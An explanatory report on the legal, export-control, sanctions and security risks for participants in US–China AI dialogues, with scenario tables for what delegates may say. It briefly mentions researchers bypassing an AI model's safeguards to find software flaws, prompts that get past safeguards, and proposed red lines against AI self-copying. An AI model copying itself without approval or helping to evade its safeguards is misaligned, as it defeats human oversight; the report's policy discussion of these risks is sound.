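# Legal, counterintelligence and personal security risks for participants in US–China AI dialogues

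## What are US–China AI dialogues, and who in them is at risk?

US–China AI dialogues are recurring meetings at which Americans and Chinese discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what their governments might do about them together. Diplomats classify such meetings by who attends. In a Track I dialogue, officials negotiate for their governments. In a Track II dialogue, non-officials from rival states discuss matters their governments dispute. They are usually professors, think-tank staff and retired officials, and sometimes company employees. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, officials also attend, but in a private capacity, so nothing they say commits their ministry. American and Soviet scientists met unofficially about nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, because people without government instructions can try out ideas that a diplomat could not mention without seeming to concede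 them.

In practice the labels are loose. On 12 November 2026, a "U.S.-China Political Dialogue" in Beijing brought people from American political parties and business together with Chinese government departments, think tanks and universities, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Xinhua gave it no track number, and it is hard to say which would fit. "Non-official" is also ambiguous on the Chinese side, where most universities and the better-known think tanks belong to the state. A Tsinghua professor in a Track II dialogue holds no government post but works for a public institution, which usually has to approve the trip.

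### Three series

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, looked back on seven years in such a dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation held on the sidelines of a United Nations conference. He and the host, Ryan Hass, also discussed AI-enabled cyber and biological risks and the prospects for renewed government talks. The Brookings–Tsinghua series is the closest to military questions, so a careless answer there could do the most damage.

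The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, a New York non-profit, runs a broader Track II dialogue on the digital economy. It held the eighth round with the China-U.S. Green Fund in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, and the two sides published an agreed text, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). The participants spoke off the record about semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. They recommended that neither country mount cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres, that the two sides work on compatible methods for testing models, and that leading labs and safety experts start a dialogue on "loss of control", meaning cases in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They also found that the Chinese word 安全, which covers both safety and security, does not match what Americans mean by "AI security". This ambiguity matters to anyone under a legal restriction,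 because a question about a model's 安全 might concern its tendency to give dangerous answers, which researchers routinely discuss in print, or how a company protects the model from theft, which they mostly do not discuss publicly.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together more scientists than strategists, including some from countries other than the US and China. The series began in Britain in October 2023, then met in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. Participants, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, have signed public statements. The Beijing statement proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

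Off-the-record dialogues keep private who said what, but often not who attended. The National Committee, for example, published the names and posts of both delegations. The Chinese group was about twice the size of the American one, which had eight members. Dennis Blair, listed as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina, led the Americans. He is also a retired admiral who served as US Director of National Intelligence in 2009 and 2010. Any Chinese security officer can easily find that out, and may draw conclusions about the other seven Americans.

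Neither list included anyone from a leading AI developer. The participants asked for AI companies to join future rounds and suggested spinning off a separate AI dialogue. If organizers follow this advice, the talks will become better informed, and participants will know far more that their governments and employers want kept confidential.

### Where the official talks stand

The two governments held one round of official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and then did not continue them. By October 2025, the participants in the digital economy dialogue described Track II as "often serving as the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on issues the governments were not addressing. That is no longer quite true, though how much has changed is less clear than the headlines suggest.

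Accounts of the Beijing summit of May 2026 differ. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that the two sides agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalize it. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had been established. The first exchange had taken place within trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments confirmed the dialogue, promised another round in November and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Washington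 calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to the two official texts reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

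President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese report, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. Five days after Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due in November. The two leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

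The unofficial meetings still have a purpose. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the competition itself would change little, and they noted that the alert system has no role for the private companies that build the models. Officials and state media also draw on people in the unofficial meetings. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, spoke to core participants in Track II talks, among others, before setting out a likely November agenda of risk grading and incident reporting in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

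Warmer relations between the leaders have not changed how prosecutors and security agencies act, however. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed in Beijing in May, federal prosecutors unsealed charges that a Californian mayor had acted as an illegal agent of China (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. On 8 September three US agencies named six Chinese AI firms in a similar accusation, which Beijing called groundless. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the talk was of the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

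More fundamentally, better relations do not make participants safe because each government can see the talks as a way for the other to gather intelligence. Former US officials told Chow that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument for holding talks, but to Chinese officials it is close to a description of intelligence collection. American agencies can reason the same way about what Chinese participants take home.

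### Why unofficial status gives no immunity

Participants in unofficial talks do not have the official status that gives diplomats immunity. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which binds both countries, a state appoints its diplomats and notifies the host country, which can reject or expel them but may not arrest or prosecute them. Chinese police may question, search or detain a professor who flies to Beijing on an ordinary visa, as they could any other visitor. American border officers and the FBI may do the same to a Chinese professor who lands in San Francisco.

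A separate treaty, the 1969 Convention on Special Missions, covers temporary delegations, but only those that represent a state and travel with the host's consent, and neither the United States nor China has joined it. Serving officials attend Track 1.5 dialogues in a private capacity, and so outside the official role that might carry protection. A diplomatic passport does not change this, because immunity comes from accreditation.

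Many dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule is a promise among the people present and gives them no legal privilege, so an American prosecutor can still subpoena their notes and a Chinese investigator can still search their phones. A foreigner under arrest can ask for consular access, which is a visit from home-country officials. These officials may help to find a lawyer and inform the family, but they cannot order a release.

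### What can go wrong

Legal risk begins with the information participants share. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. If a scientist in Boston explains controlled technology or releases controlled source code to a Chinese visitor, the EAR treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Giving the same explanation in Beijing is an ordinary export. Most academic talk is exempt because the EAR exclude published information, meaning information open to the public without restriction, and largely exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and whose researchers have accepted no secrecy limits. BIS can also send a company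 an is-informed letter, a notice that it needs a licence for exports the general rules may not cover. One such letter, from June 2026, concerned AI models.

Chinese law focuses more on the state's information than on lists of technology. A state secret is formally classified information. A work secret is unclassified official information that could still do harm if leaked. This second category is much less clearly defined, and a visitor may have no way to know that a document or remark falls into it.

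Participants can face professional consequences without committing a crime. Employers can dismiss them, agencies can withdraw their security clearances, and Chinese institutions can refuse permission for the next trip. In the United States, the rules and checks meant to stop foreign governments from exploiting research are called research security, and they include a duty to disclose foreign ties. A scientist who forgets to report a paid trip can lose a grant.

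Intelligence services are also interested in the meetings. The main one on the Chinese side is the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which handles both foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, so it may want to recruit a visitor or to investigate one. Much of the work is hard to notice, such as elicitation, which means drawing out information through ordinary conversation without revealing the purpose. Conference dinners suit it well. Services can also get information from travellers' devices, so cautious travellers carry a clean device, a phone or laptop prepared for one trip that holds only what the trip needs, and wipe or retire it afterwards.

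Physical risk means losing the freedom to move, through detention or an exit ban, which is an order that stops a person from leaving a country. People often discover an exit ban only at the border. If China holds an American, the Secretary of State can designate the person as wrongfully detained, a finding that they are unjustly held abroad, which makes their release a government priority.

### The same question, put to six people

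The risk to each participant depends on what they know beyond the public record and who can punish them for saying it. Suppose a participant asks how developers should test a model for loss of control before its release. The question is proper, since *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent naming the testing of advanced models before release as a topic for the official dialogue. A university scientist can answer from published papers. An employee of a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable models, may know which tests an unreleased model failed, and a former official may know what a classified assessment concluded about such tests. A Chinese professor who advises a ministry has to judge whether the ministry's view is a work secret.

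An entry in the table means that the exposure exists, not that it is common.

| Participant | Legal | Professional | Intelligence | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US university scientist | Slight for published work, greater for unpublished code and data | Grants; disclosure of foreign ties | Access to students, drafts and colleagues | Detention or exit ban in China |
| Frontier-lab employee | EAR; trade-secret law; confidentiality contract | Dismissal | Knowledge of unreleased models | Device search or detention in China |
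| Former official with a clearance | Lasting duty to protect classified information | Loss of the clearance and of work that depends on it | Recruitment target; may look like a spy to the MSS | Detention in China on suspicion of espionage |
| Naturalized American born in China | The same US rules as for other Americans | Extra suspicion from employers and investigators | Pressure through relatives in China | As above, with possible trouble over consular access |
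| Chinese professor | State and work secrets | Travel approval; university post | Questions from the MSS after a trip; approaches by US services | Exit ban at home; questioning at the US border |
| Chinese company researcher | State secrets; Chinese technology-export rules; US law when in reach of it | Employer's ban on travel or contact | Knowledge of unreleased models, of interest to both sides | Exit ban at home; arrest in the United States in a trade-secret or export case |

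Most American participants face physical risk only while they are in China. After they leave, the remaining risks are legal and professional. Chinese participants may be most at risk when they return home, even from a meeting in Geneva or Venice, because their own authorities control their passports and jobs and decide what counts as a secret.

Chinese-born participants who have become US citizens are in the hardest position, because both governments may doubt their loyalty on the same evidence. Fluent Chinese, classmates in Beijing and parents in Shanghai make someone unusually useful in a dialogue, but investigators in either country can treat each of these as a tie to the other country. China does not recognize dual nationality, so if its police detain such a traveller and treat them as still Chinese, American consular officers may not be allowed to visit.

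## What may a participant say under US export controls?

Most of what people say at an AI dialogue needs no American licence. The EAR restrict the transfer of certain non-public technical information, including through conversation, but they do not forbid Americans to meet Chinese scientists or discuss AI with them. The rules apply in one direction only, so an American may listen to anything a Chinese counterpart chooses to explain, though the counterpart may break Chinese law by explaining it.

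Whether a remark needs a licence depends first on whether its content is "technology" or source code, who hears it and in which country, and whether it is already public or comes from research that the speaker is free to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the reach of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), settles these questions. If the content is neither public nor free to publish, the remaining questions are whether the government's control list names it and whether a rule about the recipient or the intended use applies even where the list does not.

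### Technology and its release

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or another technology, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The information counts whether it is in a drawing or only in an engineer's head. A view on which AI capabilities governments should ban is not necessary for building anything, so it falls outside the definition and the EAR, as does most discussion of history, ethics and diplomacy. A developer who explains that changing a particular setting at a particular point fixed an unstable training run is probably sharing technology under this definition.

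BIS treats any oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person as a release, in the United States or abroad, whether it happens in a slide presentation or over dinner. Letting a foreign person look at an item is also a release, but only if it reveals technology or source code (the text of a program as people write it). The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, but sending object code out of the country is still an export.

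### Who is listening, and where

Under these controls, a foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status. A Chinese citizen with a green card can hear controlled technology in Boston without a licence, but may need one to repeat it to a Chinese colleague. BIS goes by the listener's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, not birthplace, so a professor who was born in Beijing and later became Canadian counts as Canadian.

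The venue affects how the law classifies a disclosure more often than whether the disclosure is allowed. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese participant is a deemed export in Boston, but an ordinary export in Beijing or over a video link to Beijing. In Geneva it is a "deemed reexport" to China, because the listener comes from a country other than the one where the conversation takes place. Bringing the technology to Switzerland, including in files on a laptop, may also be an export to Switzerland. The rules apply to each listener separately, so a speaker may be allowed to tell the Swiss host something that they cannot tell the Chinese guest. Americans abroad can discuss controlled technology among themselves, as long as no foreign person receives it.

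Chinese participants can also break these rules. American technology stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so a Chinese scientist who learns controlled information in Geneva may need a licence to share it with a colleague from a third country. BIS can also penalize someone who solicits a violation or knowingly helps with one. Someone who keeps asking about an unpublished chip design is therefore at risk too.

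### Why a closed meeting is not an open conference

A participant may repeat the contents of a paper on a public website to anyone, because the paper counts as published information. The conditions are narrower for meetings. Information becomes published through "unlimited distribution" at a meeting "generally accessible to the interested public", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule as of August 2026.

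A remark does not become published merely because someone makes it at a Track II dialogue, since the organizers choose the delegates and the public cannot attend. The Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat what they heard, which may satisfy the condition on distribution, but a meeting of twenty invited guests still fails the condition on public access. A meeting held under a stricter off-the-record rule would fail both conditions.

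Until 2016, BIS had a fuller definition of an open gathering. In the wording that the online law library Chan Robles reproduces, all technically qualified members of the public had to be able to attend and take notes. In guidance from that period, available from GovInfo (2011), BIS answered that a scientist invited to give a paper on a controlled subject at a prestigious international conference needed no licence. Attendance was by invitation, but scientists in the field could apply. BIS has since replaced the definition, though Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, still explains the exclusion in terms of an "open" conference or gathering. Most dialogues meet neither standard, because nobody can apply to attend.

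The simplest remedy is to publish first. Once a researcher posts a method on a public website, with any permission the employer requires, the EAR do not restrict describing it at a closed meeting, even the next day. Answers that go beyond the posted text need a separate check against the EAR. BIS also treats a manuscript as published when the author sends it to co-authors, journal reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research or the organizers of an open conference, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. A Chinese co-author can therefore see a draft. Circulating the same draft to every delegate at a closed dialogue is harder to defend, unless each delegate falls into one of those groups.

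Dialogues that work on testing may also be able to use an exclusion for standards development. BIS excludes some technology from its export controls when people release it while developing a standard they intend to publish. The exclusion covers technology that is not on the control list or that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, and it extends to procedures for checking whether a product conforms to a standard. A group drafting a public protocol for the compatible tests that the digital economy dialogue recommended might well qualify, but a general conversation about testing probably would not.

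### Research meant for publication

The fundamental research exclusion gives university scientists wider protection, because it applies no matter who is in the room. It also covers unpublished results, if the researchers intend to publish them. A professor can privately describe last month's experiment to a Chinese colleague, as long as the professor intends to publish it and is free to do so.

Secrecy terms in a grant or contract can remove the fundamental research exclusion. It still applies if a sponsor reviews a paper to prevent accidental disclosure of its own confidential information, or if a university temporarily delays publication to protect a patent. If a government sponsor has imposed specific security controls, the researchers must satisfy them before the exclusion applies. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a company lends to a university for a project, even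 if the project is fundamental research.

Companies can also do fundamental research, but a result loses the exclusion once the company decides to keep it proprietary. Staff at frontier labs usually need permission to publish, and managers can refuse it for commercial or safety reasons. Until the company clears a result, an employee has a weak claim to be free to publish it, even if the work looks just like a professor's. The lab's reason for withholding a result is irrelevant, so a method withheld because publishing it would be dangerous is subject to the EAR just like one withheld for profit.

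### The control list and the Entity List

If no exclusion applies, the participant next checks the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives each controlled item a classification number. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are called EAR99, and most can go to China without a licence. The list covers technology for developing or producing advanced AI chips and the computers built around them. Since November 2026 it has had no entry for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Unpublished knowledge about evaluating a model or making it refuse dangerous requests is therefore probably EAR99. Participants usually can't be certain of this on their own, because they classify their own information and BIS may later disagree.

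EAR99 status does not help much if the recipient is on the Entity List, the register of foreign organizations and people that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. An American supplier usually needs a licence to provide a listed organization with anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology. Participants may still discuss policy with a listed institute's staff and give them published information, but telling an employee about an unpublished method can count as supplying it to the institute.

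The list includes organizations that dialogue organizers would want to invite. BIS added Zhipu, a leading Chinese model developer, in January 2025. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In July 2026, members of Congress questioned the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, about the agency's priorities, and S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

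A September 2025 rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the suspension lapses then, organizers will have to find out who owns a guest's employer as well as check the employer's name.

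### Help that counts as support

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US persons do as well as what they transfer. They need a licence before they knowingly support foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, military-intelligence bodies in China, or the making of advanced chips at certain Chinese plants. Support can include a service that they know may help, even if they transfer nothing subject to the EAR. An expert who advises one of these chip plants using only published papers could still need a licence.

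A short answer at a seminar is unlikely to count as a service, but spending an afternoon helping a chip plant's engineers solve a production problem might. For this section, "US person" includes anyone physically in the United States, so the same restriction applies to a Chinese researcher while visiting Boston.

### Military AI and the arms rules

Talks about military AI can fall under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. The ITAR cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, technical data about those items, and "defense services", which means helping foreigners design, make or use them. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China, so a participant cannot expect to get one.

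The ITAR's exclusions are narrower too. Information can enter the public domain through unlimited distribution at a conference, but only if the conference is open to the public and held in the United States. The fundamental research exclusion covers research at accredited American universities but not at company laboratories. Assistance with a weapon can be a defense service even when the adviser uses only public information.

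Much of what diplomats mean by military AI falls outside these controls. Participants can discuss whether a human should authorize every nuclear launch, or how two navies should signal that a drone has malfunctioned, without giving technical data about a weapon. They can also describe in general terms what a system is for. But explaining how an American targeting system fuses its sensor data, or how to make a drone resist jamming, can disclose technical data. Americans who learn that someone has transferred such data to China must immediately inform the State Department, so one participant's slip can oblige the rest of the delegation to report it.

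### How export controls reached AI models

The rules described so far were written largely for machines, materials and conventional software. BIS first tried to control AI models themselves in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and planned to refuse most licence applications, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not published. The entry had little to do with conversation, because a model's weights are billions of numbers, too many to pass on in speech, and a participant who described how a model behaved did not hand them over.

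Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced plans to withdraw it. Kessler instructed BIS officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text remained in the regulations, so companies had to judge for themselves how much of it to follow, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to rule on the announcement's legal status.

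#### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person received two of them, Mythos and Fable. The requirement covered foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. It could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

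BIS regularly uses is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter that covered every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The department based it on its power under the 2018 act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

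Mayer Brown raised several objections. BIS had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also covered access through an API, the connection by which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. (China's government left API access out of the controls on 23 AI technologies that it proposed in October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).)

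Mayer Brown also inferred that BIS did not yet have power over remote access, because a bill in Congress would grant it. That inference is weaker, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already claims. The mismatch between the second legal ground and the letter's reach is a more serious problem. The firm accepted that there was a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use the models, but it is hard to see how that fear justifies requiring a licence for a British engineer at Anthropic's own office.

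Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that used Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a letter exempting a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

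The directive ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the two models no longer needed a licence, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. Because the department withdrew the directive so soon, a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

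#### What applies now

No public export rule now singles out AI models. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A search of the new rule for "artificial intelligence" may miss the relevant passages, because BIS now follows an executive order that replaces the term with "Super Intelligence".

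The same rule added section 744.24, which restricts chips bound for data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The section also covers associated software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. BIS also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips and related technology for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients. An organizer who moves a technical discussion of chips from Beijing to Singapore may therefore still have a licensing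 problem, including with Singaporean participants.

BIS could also send another private letter. Kessler told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to. He described the current approach as voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But he said companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An outside participant cannot look up such a letter, so lab employees need to ask their company's export lawyers before each meeting whether one is in force.

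### Five remarks in Geneva

Suppose an employee of an American frontier lab attends a closed dialogue in Geneva. The Chinese guests include a researcher whose company is on the Entity List and a professor whose university is not. The lab has received no is-informed letter. The table shows how the EAR would likely apply, but doesn't cover sanctions law or the lab's own confidentiality rules.

| Remark | To the professor | To the listed company's researcher |
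|---|---|---|
| A published evaluation result | No licence | No licence |
| An unpublished safeguard method | Probably no licence | Licence needed |
| A policy view | No licence | No licence |
| Engineering detail about a chip cluster | Licence needed if the control list covers it | Licence needed |
| A live demonstration of an unreleased model | Unsettled | Unsettled, with more risk |

If a lab's public report gives an evaluation result, for example the share of dangerous biology questions that a model refused to answer, an employee can repeat that figure to anyone. Problems usually arise with follow-up questions, such as which prompts got past the safeguards. If the lab has not published those prompts, an employee who answers is no longer repeating published information.

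The safeguard method, say a way of training a second model to spot and block harmful answers, is subject to the EAR because the lab has decided to keep it secret. It is probably classified as EAR99, which is enough to require a licence to share it with the listed company. A university scientist who had developed the same method and meant to publish it could describe it to both guests. The lab's employee should ask the lab to publish the method before the trip, or else discuss only what it is meant to achieve.

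A policy view, such as that developers should halt training when a model learns to copy itself, contains no technology. The discussion can become technical if someone asks how the lab would detect the copying. A participant who answers "We would want outside testers to confirm it" is still discussing policy, but describing the lab's unpublished detection software would be technical.

Detail about the chip cluster needs the most care. The fact that a lab runs a very large cluster or uses a great deal of power is general information and often public, but the way its engineers connect thousands of chips to train one model without stalling may be controlled technology. The list entries generally cover only technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance, so they don't cover much of the routine knowledge about running data centres. Speakers can't reliably make this distinction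 in casual conversation. Even unlisted detail may need a licence if the speaker knows that the professor will pass it to a restricted user.

The demonstration is hardest to classify. Suppose the model runs on a server in California and the guests type questions into the employee's laptop. Under BIS's older view of remote access, the guests receive no technology merely by using the model. In June the department took the opposite view for two models, then withdrew the requirement without publishing a general rule. The model's answers may also release controlled technology that nobody in the room had planned to discuss, for example by explaining how to design an advanced chip. If the employee lends a guest a password knowing that the access will release controlled technology, BIS requires the same authorization as for releasing the technology itself. If the laptop held the weights, taking it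 to Geneva would itself be an export. A sensible employee would show published examples instead of running the model.

A participant can ask BIS for advice in advance, but BIS's classification of an item does not determine whether the item is subject to the EAR.

### Penalties and prosecutions

A person who wilfully violates the EAR faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Civil penalties do not require intent. In 2025 the maximum was about $375,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater. BIS can also bar a person from taking part in exports. The ITAR has the same criminal maximum and a civil maximum above $1.2 million. Because criminal penalties require wilfulness, an honest mistake in conversation is much more likely to bring a civil case or a warning than a prison sentence. Someone who realizes afterwards that they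 said too much should speak to a lawyer before emailing the other participants. They can also report the mistake to BIS voluntarily, which usually reduces the penalty.

It is unclear whether prosecutors have ever charged anyone for a remark at a US–China dialogue. BIS can close a case with a warning letter, so a minor case might not become public. The best-known export control conviction of an academic arose from military research. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to improve the flight of drones. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data controlled under the arms export rules, and took some of it on a lecture trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence. Roth had ignored a warning from the university's export control officer, which helped prosecutors prove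 that he acted wilfully.

It is also unclear how far the Constitution protects speech from export controls. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code could be protected speech and that the export licensing system restrained it unlawfully. The court then withdrew the decision for a rehearing, and the government relaxed the encryption rules before the judges settled the question. A participant charged for an explanation given at a seminar could raise the same defence, but it is uncertain whether courts would accept it. Enforcement may also increase, because BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

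## How do other US laws and research-security rules treat contact with Chinese counterparts?

No federal law forbids private Americans from talking with Chinese scientists or officials about AI. Outside export control, people usually get into trouble over related conduct, such as paying a sanctioned company's hotel bill, lobbying Congress at a Chinese ministry's request, or leaving a Chinese appointment off a grant form. Prosecutors who charged American professors over links with China in recent years relied mostly on similar omissions.

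### Sanctioned people and listed companies

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), people and organizations whose property the US government has frozen. Without a licence, Americans may not give money, goods or services to an SDN or accept them from one. The ban also covers companies at least half owned by SDNs. The Entity List is much narrower and restricts only the supply of items subject to the EAR. An organizer may therefore pay for a researcher from an Entity List company to fly to Geneva, but would need a licence to pay an SDN's airfare. An organizer who pays an SDN without checking the SDN list can still owe a civil penalty, because civil liability does not depend on intent.

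Few of the Chinese organizations likely to send someone to an AI dialogue are SDNs. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the Entity List and on a Treasury list that restricts investment in their securities, but neither is an SDN. Dialogues on cyber risk need more care, because in January 2025 the Treasury designated Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, for its part in hacking American networks.

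Conversation has some protection even when the listener is an SDN. The law behind most sanctions does not let the president block the import or export of information, "regardless of format or medium of transmission", according to the U.S. Code. It separately protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value. A participant can therefore give a sanctioned person a published paper and probably discuss it. OFAC reads the information exemption as covering only material that already exists, so drafting a testing plan for a sanctioned company would probably be a prohibited service. The exemption also excludes some export-controlled information.

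The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, confused these lists in March 2026. Their handbook, released on 23 March, linked to an OFAC search tool that covers more than the SDN list, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Researchers took this as a ban on papers from companies such as Huawei and SMIC. CAST, China's largest federation of science and technology professionals, announced a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. On 27 March the organizers apologized and said that a miscommunication with their lawyers had led them to link to restrictions "significantly broader" than those they had to follow (NeurIPS, 2026). CAST still refused to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when it assesses scientists' work, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation*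 (2026) reported.

NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and people or institutions that represent or are affiliated with them. It may still go further than the law requires, because it treats peer review as a prohibited service. In 2004, OFAC told the engineering association IEEE that it could review and copy-edit papers from Iran without a licence. However, that ruling concerned a sanctioned country rather than individual SDNs, so it may not apply to them.

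Dialogue organizers screen their guests with the same search tool that was involved in the publishing dispute. When it returns a match, they need to check which list the name is on before withdrawing an invitation. A mistaken exclusion can also harm Chinese scientists who were not excluded, as happened when CAST stopped crediting their papers.

### Acting at a foreign government's request

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, even if they are unpaid. A Chinese university or foundation can be a foreign principal, since the term is not limited to governments. Academic and scientific work is exempt until it becomes an attempt to influence American policy.

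Section 951 of the federal criminal code covers anyone who agrees to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. The work does not have to be political. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with five under FARA.

Suppose an American leaves a dialogue convinced that the two countries should share more data on AI incidents, and tells a senator so. She need not register, because she is speaking for herself. But if a Chinese delegate had asked her to take his institute's proposal to the senator's staff, and she had agreed, prosecutors could argue that she was acting at a foreign principal's request. Courts have required something more definite than a general appeal for support, but how definite the request must be depends on the circumstances. Dialogues often produce joint recommendations, and participants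 are safer if each side decides for itself what to do with them.

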